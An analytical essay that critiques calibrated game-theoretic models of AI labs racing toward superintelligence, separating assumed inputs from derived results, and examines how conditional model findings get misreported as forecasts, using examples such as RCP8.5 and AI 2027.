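
A government can find estimates of how dangerous racing is in Gan's paper on three AI laboratories. The paper covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all of a company's machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all must follow one rule on how much computing power goes into research, it lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent.

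Only the last two numbers are results. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs, as Gan says in the paper. But a reader can easily mistake them for findings when they appear in the same sentence as the 69 months.

### Calibration and estimation

Estimating a parameter means collecting data about the world and working out which values fit the data. Calibrating a model means choosing some numbers that the model should reproduce and setting its parameters so that it does. Those numbers can be measurements or guesses.

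In Gan's model, the parameter κ determines how much a head start helps a lab win the prize of commercial leadership. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by e^κ. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

An economist could try to estimate κ from the history of technology. Suppose she found 100 contests between two firms in which one had a year's head start, and the firm with the head start won 71. Its odds were then 71 to 29, which gives a κ of about 0.075. But with only 100 contests, her 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.11. In Gan's model, the labs put roughly 8 percent of their computing power into research if κ is at the bottom of that range, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, if it is at the top. So even with these data, she couldn't tell how hard the labs race.

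Gan had no data of this kind, and he says his numbers "are not estimates". He got κ by solving an equation, and he lists it as 0.075034. The extra digits show only that he solved the equation accurately, though they make the number look like a careful measurement.

### Where the numbers come from

Four of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post on how the US government could slow AI development. The proposals took "the better part of a week". The project writes that it is "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to align AI, then offers some numbers "for the sake of example".

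In the example, imaginary risk assessors conclude that a takeoff at full speed would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a government cap on the risk from each of the three companies could lower this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also gives 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, but that figure is also a judgement, not a measurement.

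The table sorts the main numbers by origin. Gan's paper has a longer table that does the same.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk with a safety regime | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
| Research share of racing labs | 50% | Gan's assumption |
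| Prize as a share of the industry's value | 50% | Gan's assumption |
| Discount rate, r | 0.25% a month | Gan's assumption |
| Productivity of safety research | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Contest sensitivity, κ | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | Result |
| Takeoff under a common rule | 69 months | Result |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | Result |

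In the blog post, 40 percent is the risk under a system of assessors and caps. Gan instead treated it as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, so that he could work out how much safety researchers learn in a month. He says this is his own modelling assumption.

### The racing hurdle

Each of the three labs in the model divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each lab chooses its share for capabilities research once and keeps to it. Going faster leaves a lab's safety researchers less time to learn before each more dangerous system arrives, but going slower exposes people to the existing systems for longer. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the payoffs of all three labs.

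Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A risk of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The "value of a month", V, is how much H falls when development takes one month longer. At a 50 percent research share, V is 8.3 percent, so an extra month lowers H by 0.083, which reduces a 75 percent risk to about 73 percent.

To see when a lab would stop speeding up, suppose the three labs are level and one of them finishes a month sooner. Getting its payoff a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. Its chance of winning the prize also rises from 33.3 to 35 percent. If each lab keeps 1 whoever wins, the prize is worth 3, and a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning expects 3 × 1/3 + 1 = 2. The better odds add 3 × 0.0167 = 0.05, a gain of 2.5 percent. Speeding up by a month is therefore worth 2.75 percent of the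 lab's expected payoff.

The lab sets this gain against the danger it adds. Since it accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, saving a month raises the total by V/3. The lab stops speeding up when V/3 equals 2.75 percent, which means that V is 8.25 percent. Gan calls this value the racing hurdle, and for N labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, the first term is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent.

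Under a common rule, every lab finishes at the same time, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. The industry as a whole bears all the danger. Saving a month gains only the 0.25 percent, so the best rule slows the labs until V has fallen to that level, whereas the racing hurdle is 33 times as high.

### How the 69 months come out

In the baseline, V falls to 0.25 percent when each lab puts only 0.06 percent of its computing power into research. The length of takeoff, T, then follows from the research share x. With Gan's assumptions about computing power and research, the formula is

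2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

For x = 0.0006 this gives 69 months. Takeoff lasts only about four times as long even though the research share is over 800 times smaller. This is partly because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the labs do. Over 69 months it grows about 2,900-fold, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research.

These are real results because nobody could have read them off the list of inputs, but they are sensitive to inputs that nobody has measured. If the discount rate were 9 percent a year instead of 3, the best common rule would satisfy V = 0.75 percent, and takeoff would last 55 months with a risk of 12 percent. If safety research were twice as productive as in the baseline, the best rule would allow a research share of almost 2 percent, and by the same formula takeoff would last about 40 months.

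The 69 months is also in tension with the source of the inputs. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down within the United States can buy "at most a year or so" before China catches up, unless China also regulates. The labs in Gan's model have no foreign rivals. But he also works out the best common rule that delays takeoff by no more than 12 months, which gives a takeoff of 30 months and a risk of 47 percent. For someone who accepts the blog post's view of China, this is a better guide to a purely American rule than the headline result.

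### Why the labs race at exactly 50 percent

The racing labs choose a research share of 50 percent because Gan set κ so that they would. At that share V is 8.25 percent, and discounting and shared danger account for only 0.75 percent. The contest has to supply the other 7.5 percent:

κ × (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 7.5 percent,

which gives a κ of 7.5 percent, or 0.075.

Assuming that racing labs use 25 percent of their computing power for research would have given a κ of 0.061, and assuming 75 percent would have given 0.082. In each case the labs in the model would have raced at the assumed speed, so the model's match with the 50 percent figure is not evidence for the model.

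Gan also points out that the equation fixes only the product of κ and π, so it can't be used to distinguish a valuable prize from a decisive head start. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value, κ would have to be 0.15, and a one-year lead would multiply a lab's odds by six. If the prize were three quarters, κ would have to be 0.05, and the same lead would nearly double the odds.

The exercise does establish that if labs really put half their computing power into research, and if the danger is as great as Gan assumes, then impatience and shared danger can't explain their speed. The only other explanation in the model is the contest. Real labs might instead race because their leaders think the risk is far below 75 percent, which would make a month of delay worth much less to them. The model leaves this out because its labs know the true hazard.

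### Changing the inputs

Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the calculations at 25 percent. A common rule still lowers the risk, from 25 to 4 percent, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent.

To keep the labs at a 50 percent research share, κ also has to fall, to about 0.01, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by 1.12 instead of 2.5. This drop makes sense only because κ accounts for whatever part of the labs' speed the other assumptions leave unexplained. It would be strange if κ described the market, because customers have no reason to care less about who came first when a catastrophe is less likely.

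V at a given research share is proportional to H, so it falls to 0.75 percent when H is about 0.126, a risk of 11.8 percent. At lower risks, discounting and shared danger alone push the labs beyond 50 percent, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. κ would then have to be negative, as if the market rewarded labs for being late. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, all below this limit. He argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff happens. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the right figure is above 11.8 percent.

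The fit also fails when takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls within less time, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, V rises only until the research share reaches 16 percent and then falls. A lab whose rivals are at 50 percent would do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it can, so 50 percent isn't an equilibrium. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's own model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this stretch, so some of them fall where the fit fails, while his baseline is at the slow end of the range.

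The direction of Gan's result is much less sensitive to the inputs than the headline numbers are. The labs can still race when the fit fails. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens takeoff to 12 months, they race at the 95 percent limit. A common rule also still helps. For full-speed takeoffs between 9 and 36 months, the best rule gives a takeoff of 63 to 84 months and a risk of 4 to 10 percent.

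### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Gan also asks how much of the gap between racing and a common rule is due to the contest, and how much to each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others. One can separate the two by making the prize a lottery, which removes the contest. The labs then cut their research share to 0.33 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. This closes 63 points of the 69-point gap, or 91 percent.

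He could instead start by making each lab count all the danger from its own research. The labs then stop where V is 2.75 percent, and the risk is 33 percent. Removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, which is only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates is three times as responsive to every reason for speed, including the prize.

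| Risk at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

Neither order is the correct one. Gan gives the average for both levels of risk in his abstract, beside the larger numbers, which many authors wouldn't do. The average is above one half at one level of risk and below it at the other, so these calculations can't establish whether the contest is the main cause of the danger. That depends on the level of risk, which is an input.

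### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord asks for four layers of safety controls (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, and make sure they don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor should do the same. Fourth, an independent board committee should oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

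Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The accord's text mentions that laws might follow but, as Gan says, it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

Gan concludes from this that the accord doesn't slow the race in the model. The conclusion is correct, but it takes no calculation. The racing hurdle depends on the number of labs, the discount rate, κ and the size of the prize. Gan assumes that the accord changes none of these, so the labs race as before. The same would be true of any agreement that left them unchanged.

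Whether the accord slows real companies depends on whether that assumption is true. An auditor might find a fault that takes two months to repair, and the board might hold back the system until it is fixed. In the model, safety work never causes such delays. Large customers might also refuse to buy a system before an auditor has approved it, which would make being first less valuable. If this halved κ, Gan's figures show that the labs would cut their research share to 8 percent, takeoff would last 29 months and the risk would fall to 49 percent. I know of no evidence that the accord will have an effect this large, but the model can't rule it out because it assumes from the start that there is no such effect.

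The model also fixes in advance the amount of safety work, which the accord is meant to increase. Gan had to fix it because revenue from customers doesn't count towards the labs' payoffs, so a lab that could choose freely would move the 45 percent of its computing power that serves customers to safety. The model therefore can't show whether audits would make labs do more safety work.

Gan can only impose more safety spending and calculate the result. If every lab has to spend 25 percent on safety, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs raise their research share to 75 percent. By the formula above, takeoff then lasts about 16 months. An accord that had this effect would make the race slightly faster and a good deal safer, so an accord can help without slowing the race. With 25 percent going to safety and 75 percent to research, the labs spend nothing on serving customers.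 No real company could do that for long, so the true effect on speed is probably smaller.

Gan admits most of this. He writes that the model doesn't cover how well the audits work, and he lists the fixed safety effort and the missing revenue among its limits. He also lists the fact that the labs choose their speed once and can't react to one another. This limit affects his further claim that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold either. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, where firms can see a rival break away and respond at once, such a pledge sometimes holds.

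### Checking a calibrated model

The same checks work for any model with numbers in it:

1. **Sort the numbers** into measurements, assumptions, fitted values and results. In Gan's table of parameters, no value is a measurement of an AI lab.
2. **Trace each assumption to its first appearance.** It may have begun as an example, or it may have described something else.
3. **Ignore any match that the fitting guarantees**, and look for an implication that the modeller didn't use. In Gan's model, one is that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5. Someone could compare this with what happened in other technology markets.
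4. **Vary the assumptions as widely as informed people disagree about them.** Do this once with the fitted values recalculated and once with them held fixed, and note where no fit exists. A result that keeps its direction throughout deserves more trust than its size does.
5. **Find the symbol that the policy changes.** If there isn't one, the modeller has assumed that the policy doesn't affect incentives. The next step is to look for evidence about that assumption, such as whether an auditor's findings have ever delayed a release.

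## How qualitative results come to be read as forecasts, and how to prevent it

Most people never see the algebra of a race model. They read the abstract, a news story or a sentence in someone else's paper, and in any of these a conditional result can become a forecast, often through a change of only a word or two. Sometimes the modellers make the change themselves. Five such errors are easy to find in print.

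### Dropping "in the model"

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say in their abstract that they are studying a model. Two sentences later they write, "Fragmentation increases total speed and conditional doom risk." This means that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Economists will mentally add "in the model", but other readers may not.

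The result changed again in the University of Chicago's news story *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, whose headline ends with "new study finds". In the story, each firm "devotes a larger share of its resources toward speed" when new competitors arrive. This could be read as a survey result about real companies, and it leaves out the fixed pool of resources. The result in the abstract is about dividing the same resources among more firms, whereas a company that enters a real market usually brings its own money and staff. The word "finds" is also ambiguous, because people use it both for discoveries about the world and for proofs about a model.

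The university still kept several hedges. The headline has "may" and the main finding has "can". The strangest result, that firms may race even when achieving AGI would be bad for them, is qualified by "the model suggests there may be circumstances". The advice about giving firms more resources applies only "in some market situations".

Policy papers cite race models in a similar way. In their RAND paper, Abraham and colleagues describe the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues as a framework for studying "countries' strategic choices", and write that it "demonstrates that certain interventions decrease disaster risk". But the players in that model are teams, not countries, and the model has no interventions, only parameters such as enmity. The relevant theorem is that risk never rises when enmity falls.

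### Turning "can" into "will"

The RAND game is a prisoner's dilemma only if c, the shared cost of acceleration, is below a threshold. But Abraham and colleagues write in their foreword that the model "suggests that incentives will continue to be aligned with accelerated development" until countries find ways to coordinate. The word "will" makes this a forecast, and "continue" implies that incentives already favour acceleration. Whether they do depends on c, which nobody has measured, and on what each country expects the other to do.

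A result can safely be stated with "will" if the sentence also gives the condition that the proof assumes. Later in the paper, Abraham and colleagues write that if both countries think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, both "will prioritize acceleration over risk mitigation", though this isn't quite the condition in the proof.

In the earlier example, the threshold was 1.6 and being first was worth 8 more than being second. If c were 5, the countries would be well above the threshold, and both could hold back if they trusted each other. Comparing 5 with 8 makes the benefits of being first seem to outweigh the risks, but accelerating only improves a country's chance of being first, so the country gains far less than 8.

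### Turning a possible cause into the actual one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove that firms in their model can keep racing even when AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to the University of Chicago, this "helps explain a conundrum": some leaders of AI companies warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions in it. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) published the story first, and in its version the next sentence began "The model helps explain why". The university's version has only "that dynamic" there, which sounds like something a reporter has observed.

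But the proof can't rule out other reasons, such as a belief that disaster is unlikely. Bueno de Mesquita, as quoted by the university, is more careful. He says firms "may support regulation" in some circumstances, because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Modellers make this mistake too, not only press offices. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that investors will wait when the future is very unclear, yet the United States and China are investing faster in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan writes "We resolve this puzzle" and presents a model in which each side fears that the other will move first. This is one possible explanation, but to resolve the puzzle Tan would also have to rule out others, such as that leaders acknowledge the danger in public but don't really believe in it.

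### Turning an assumption into an estimate

Gan explains that his 75 percent risk of catastrophe began as an example in a blog post, but the figure will look like an estimate if people quote it without that explanation. Climate researchers have already had this problem with a scenario called RCP8.5.

Scientists published RCP8.5 in 2011 as one of four emissions scenarios for climate modellers to use as inputs. It describes a world without climate policy in which coal use rises fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that it represented roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. A collection of scenarios isn't a random sample of possible futures, so this doesn't mean RCP8.5 had a 10 percent chance of happening. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) quotes Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the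 work on emissions scenarios, as saying that RCP8.5 was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

Many researchers called the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were where the world was heading without climate action. Hausfather counted "thousands of published papers" that did so, according to Reason's *Worst-Case 'Climate Porn' Is Counterproductive to Addressing Real Climate Change*. He and his co-authors partly blame poor communication between the energy researchers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, also blame the competing demands of different disciplines. The mistake was understandable, since global emissions had grown by 30 percent in the decade before 2011. According to Climate Matters, some scientists still defended the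 scenario in 2020 as the closest match to emissions up to then.

The misreading distorts later judgements too. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than a new scenario based on current policies. Anyone who took RCP8.5 as an estimate of what would otherwise have happened would conclude that policy and cheaper clean energy have already prevented about 1.7°C of warming. Hausfather and colleagues compare the new scenario with the average no-policy scenario instead, and find a difference of about 0.7°C.

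In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presented a new set of scenarios, none with emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. The next month, President Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The committee hadn't developed RCP8.5 or made any such admission. But people who had heard for years that RCP8.5 was the expected future could easily believe that a forecast had failed.

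An assumption can also be reported as a finding when no number is involved. Abraham and colleagues conclude that their analysis "demonstrates" that the race to AGI is marked by incremental progress. But they had already assumed incremental progress in their repeated game, by having countries earn returns from lesser AI systems.

### Treating one equilibrium as inevitable

When c is above the threshold in the RAND game, mutual restraint "is as stable as mutual acceleration", as Abraham and colleagues put it. But their title names only the prisoner's dilemma, so a reader who reads just the title will think the race can't be stopped.

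*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher, describes how this works in public debate. Many students, once they understand the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone, ask why people are still building it. The usual answer is that AGI is an arms race. That answer settles the question only if racing is the sole equilibrium, and in many race models it isn't.

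Optimists can make the same mistake. On Just Security, Martin and Kelly called mutual restraint "the rational choice for each state". In a stag hunt, restraint is rational for each state only if it trusts the other to show restraint too.

### Where exaggeration starts

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated news. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) looked for the source of the exaggeration. They compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they described and the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the article, for instance if the researchers had found that wine drinkers get cancer more often and the press office wrote that wine causes cancer.

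| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes inferred from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases. Journalists rely heavily on press releases, so they probably copied it, although a tempting result might have led press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently.

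Scientific journals exaggerated somewhat less than universities in their press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) reports exaggerated advice in 23 percent of the relevant journal press releases and exaggerated causal claims in 21 percent.

This method would miss some of the slips in reports of race models, because it compares a report with the paper's abstract, and modellers sometimes drop "in the model" there themselves. Sumner and colleagues rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, where "might increase" is weaker than "can increase" and plain "increases" is the strongest. "May push" in the University of Chicago's headline ranks below "Fragmentation increases" in the economists' abstract, so the headline would pass, although some readers will take the story for a report on real companies.

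### How readers understand "can" and "because"

Careful wording doesn't always have the intended effect. In experiments reported in *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), people who were told that a laptop battery lasts between 1.5 and 3.5 hours tended to say that it *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours and that it *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the most extreme outcome, but people who read that something can happen tend to think it probably will.

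The same person can call an unlikely outcome "possible" and later overestimate its chance. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants saw a range of forecasts for sea level. They chose a rise of 45 centimetres, which had a 10 percent chance, as an example of what was "possible", but later put its chance at 50 percent. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports the same pattern for "can", "could" and "may" in five experiments on climate projections, in Norwegian and English.

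The preference for extremes has limits. When Juanchich and colleagues let people complete a sentence that began with "It is" in their own words, so that nobody could use "can", only 15 percent of the predictions were about extreme outcomes. Most people predicted the most common outcome but still overestimated its chances.

A modeller who writes that competition "can" cause a disaster may mean only that it does so in at least one model world. Many readers will probably think the odds are closer to even. This misreading may be worse for bad news. Filkukova and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* reports experiments in which people thought that side effects that "can" happen were more common than intended benefits.

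Explanations can mislead readers as well. Myint, Leek and Jager (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, tested this with a quiz question in an online course on data analysis. All the students read about a study that found a relationship between smoking and lung cancer in a random sample. About half also read a sentence explaining that smoke contains substances that make cells cancerous. The sentence added no data, so the right answer for both groups was that the analysis showed only an association.

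In one version of the quiz, with 5,088 students, 32 percent of those who saw the explanation called the analysis causal, compared with 17 percent of the others. When the course ran again, the figures were 34 and 14 percent. Smoking does cause cancer, and the students presumably knew it, so the effect might be smaller for a less familiar claim. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people can also infer a cause without an explanation, from the phrase "is associated with" alone.

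A race model gives readers a convincing explanation, without data, of why a company might cut its safety tests. If they react as the students did, some will conclude that researchers have shown this is happening.

However, nobody appears to have tested how readers understand game-theoretic models. These experiments were about batteries, sea levels and smoking, and the press-release researchers left simulations out of their analyses of causal claims. A direct test would be easy to run. Half the participants could read RAND's sentence about what incentives "will continue" to favour, and the other half could read the condition behind it. Both groups would then estimate how likely the United States and China are to accelerate.

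### Scenarios that people remember as predictions

Readers have often mistaken scenarios for predictions. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model to compare several futures for the world's population and economy. According to Resilience's *Cassandra's curse*, by the late 1980s people remembered only that the book had predicted some sort of catastrophe, and many thought the end of the oil crisis had refuted it. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits to Constraint* reports Bjørn Lomborg's criticism and lists failed "predictions" that the world would run out of oil, gas and copper.

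Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, complained that people were still repeating "fables about things we never said" decades later. She was defending her own work, but any reader can check her point against the book. It contains optimistic scenarios too, and nobody criticizes those as failed forecasts. Reading all the scenarios as forecasts would make the book a prediction of several incompatible futures.

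*AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a less clear case. Its authors did make forecasts, and they called the story their "best guess". Eli Lifland, one of them, later said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think about, even if each is unlikely.

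The year in the title caused most of the trouble. By the time the story came out, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median, the date by which he gave even odds, from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 partly because it would be "annoying to change", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year (the mode).

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistakes in later news articles. Several newspapers implied that the project had been confident about 2027. Some also compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median in November 2025 was about 2030, which was two years later than his earlier median but three years later than the date in the title of *AI 2027*. The project has revised its forecasts since then.

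The authors had stated their uncertainty several times in the original, and they added another paragraph about it to the foreword after these articles. They also admit that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently. Putting a median in the first paragraph might have helped more than repeating the warnings.

### What to report

Anyone who writes about a race model, including its builder, can prevent most of these slips by reporting six things. The first is the model's intended use, which determines how much evidence the others need. A model used to refute the claim that rivals always race needs only a valid proof, while one used to support a treaty needs evidence about its parameters.

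The table applies the procedure to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

| What to report | For this model |
|---|---|
| Intended use | To understand what leads firms to choose speed or safety, and which policies might change their choice |
| The conditional | If firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more firms share the same total, a larger share goes to speed and AGI is more likely to end in disaster |
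| Kind of possibility | Objective for the mechanism, which shows what competition can do. Epistemic for today's companies, since nothing we know rules it out |
| Decisive assumption | Resources that go to safety don't also speed up development |
| What would overturn the result | Evidence that careful companies develop AI as fast as careless ones with the same resources. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to them |
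| What is not claimed | That disaster is likely, that the industry has passed the critical size, or that any real executive is racing for this reason |

Most of this fits into an abstract:

> We model how competition could affect the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed, which helps them reach AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms still race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of disaster in markets below the critical size and raises it in larger ones. Mergers or binding commitments to safety can therefore help in some markets. These results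 apply only if safety work takes resources away from speed. We don't estimate how likely disaster is, or whether today's AI industry has passed the critical size.

This is slightly shorter than the published abstract. It uses few hedging words and relies mainly on its last two sentences to keep readers from taking the result as a forecast. A reader can mistake "may" for "probably", but would find it hard to infer a probability from "we don't estimate how likely disaster is".

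### Do cautious results go unread?

Many scientists and press officers fear that journalists will ignore a cautious press release. The evidence from health news is fairly reassuring. Sumner and colleagues found in 2014 that 57 percent of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to news stories, compared with 50 percent of those without, a difference that chance could explain. In their 2016 study, which combined universities and journals, 48 percent of press releases that qualified their advice got coverage, compared with 56 percent of those that didn't. But only 29 releases had such a caveat, so the study could have missed a real drop in coverage.

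*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. The researchers suggested changes to the releases: some got headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, some got a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause, and some got both. News outlets covered 55 percent of releases with or without the first change, and 53 percent with the second compared with 56 percent without it.

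The trial was a weak test because press offices rejected many of the suggestions and often wrote cautiously without being asked, which made any benefit hard to see. News headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of cases when the researchers had suggested changes to the claims, and in 52 percent when they hadn't. Still, the press offices' willingness to be cautious is encouraging, and *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that exaggerated causal claims became less common after the 2014 study.

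All these studies measured whether journalists covered a result. A minister with ten minutes might still prefer a confident forecast to a conditional claim, and nobody has shown otherwise. Caveats also do little to help readers when they are presented as a long, unranked list. Abraham and colleagues list eleven limitations near the end of their paper, from second-mover advantages to the number of countries, without indicating which matter most. A busy reader will skip the list and miss that costs that rise when both countries accelerate can remove the need for verification altogether.

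Modellers should hedge less often and more specifically, and put the condition that decides the result next to the claim. For a minister who reads only one sentence about the RAND game, that sentence can still be accurate: "If accelerating adds little danger, each country will be tempted to accelerate whatever the other does, but if it adds more, both can hold back as long as each trusts the other."
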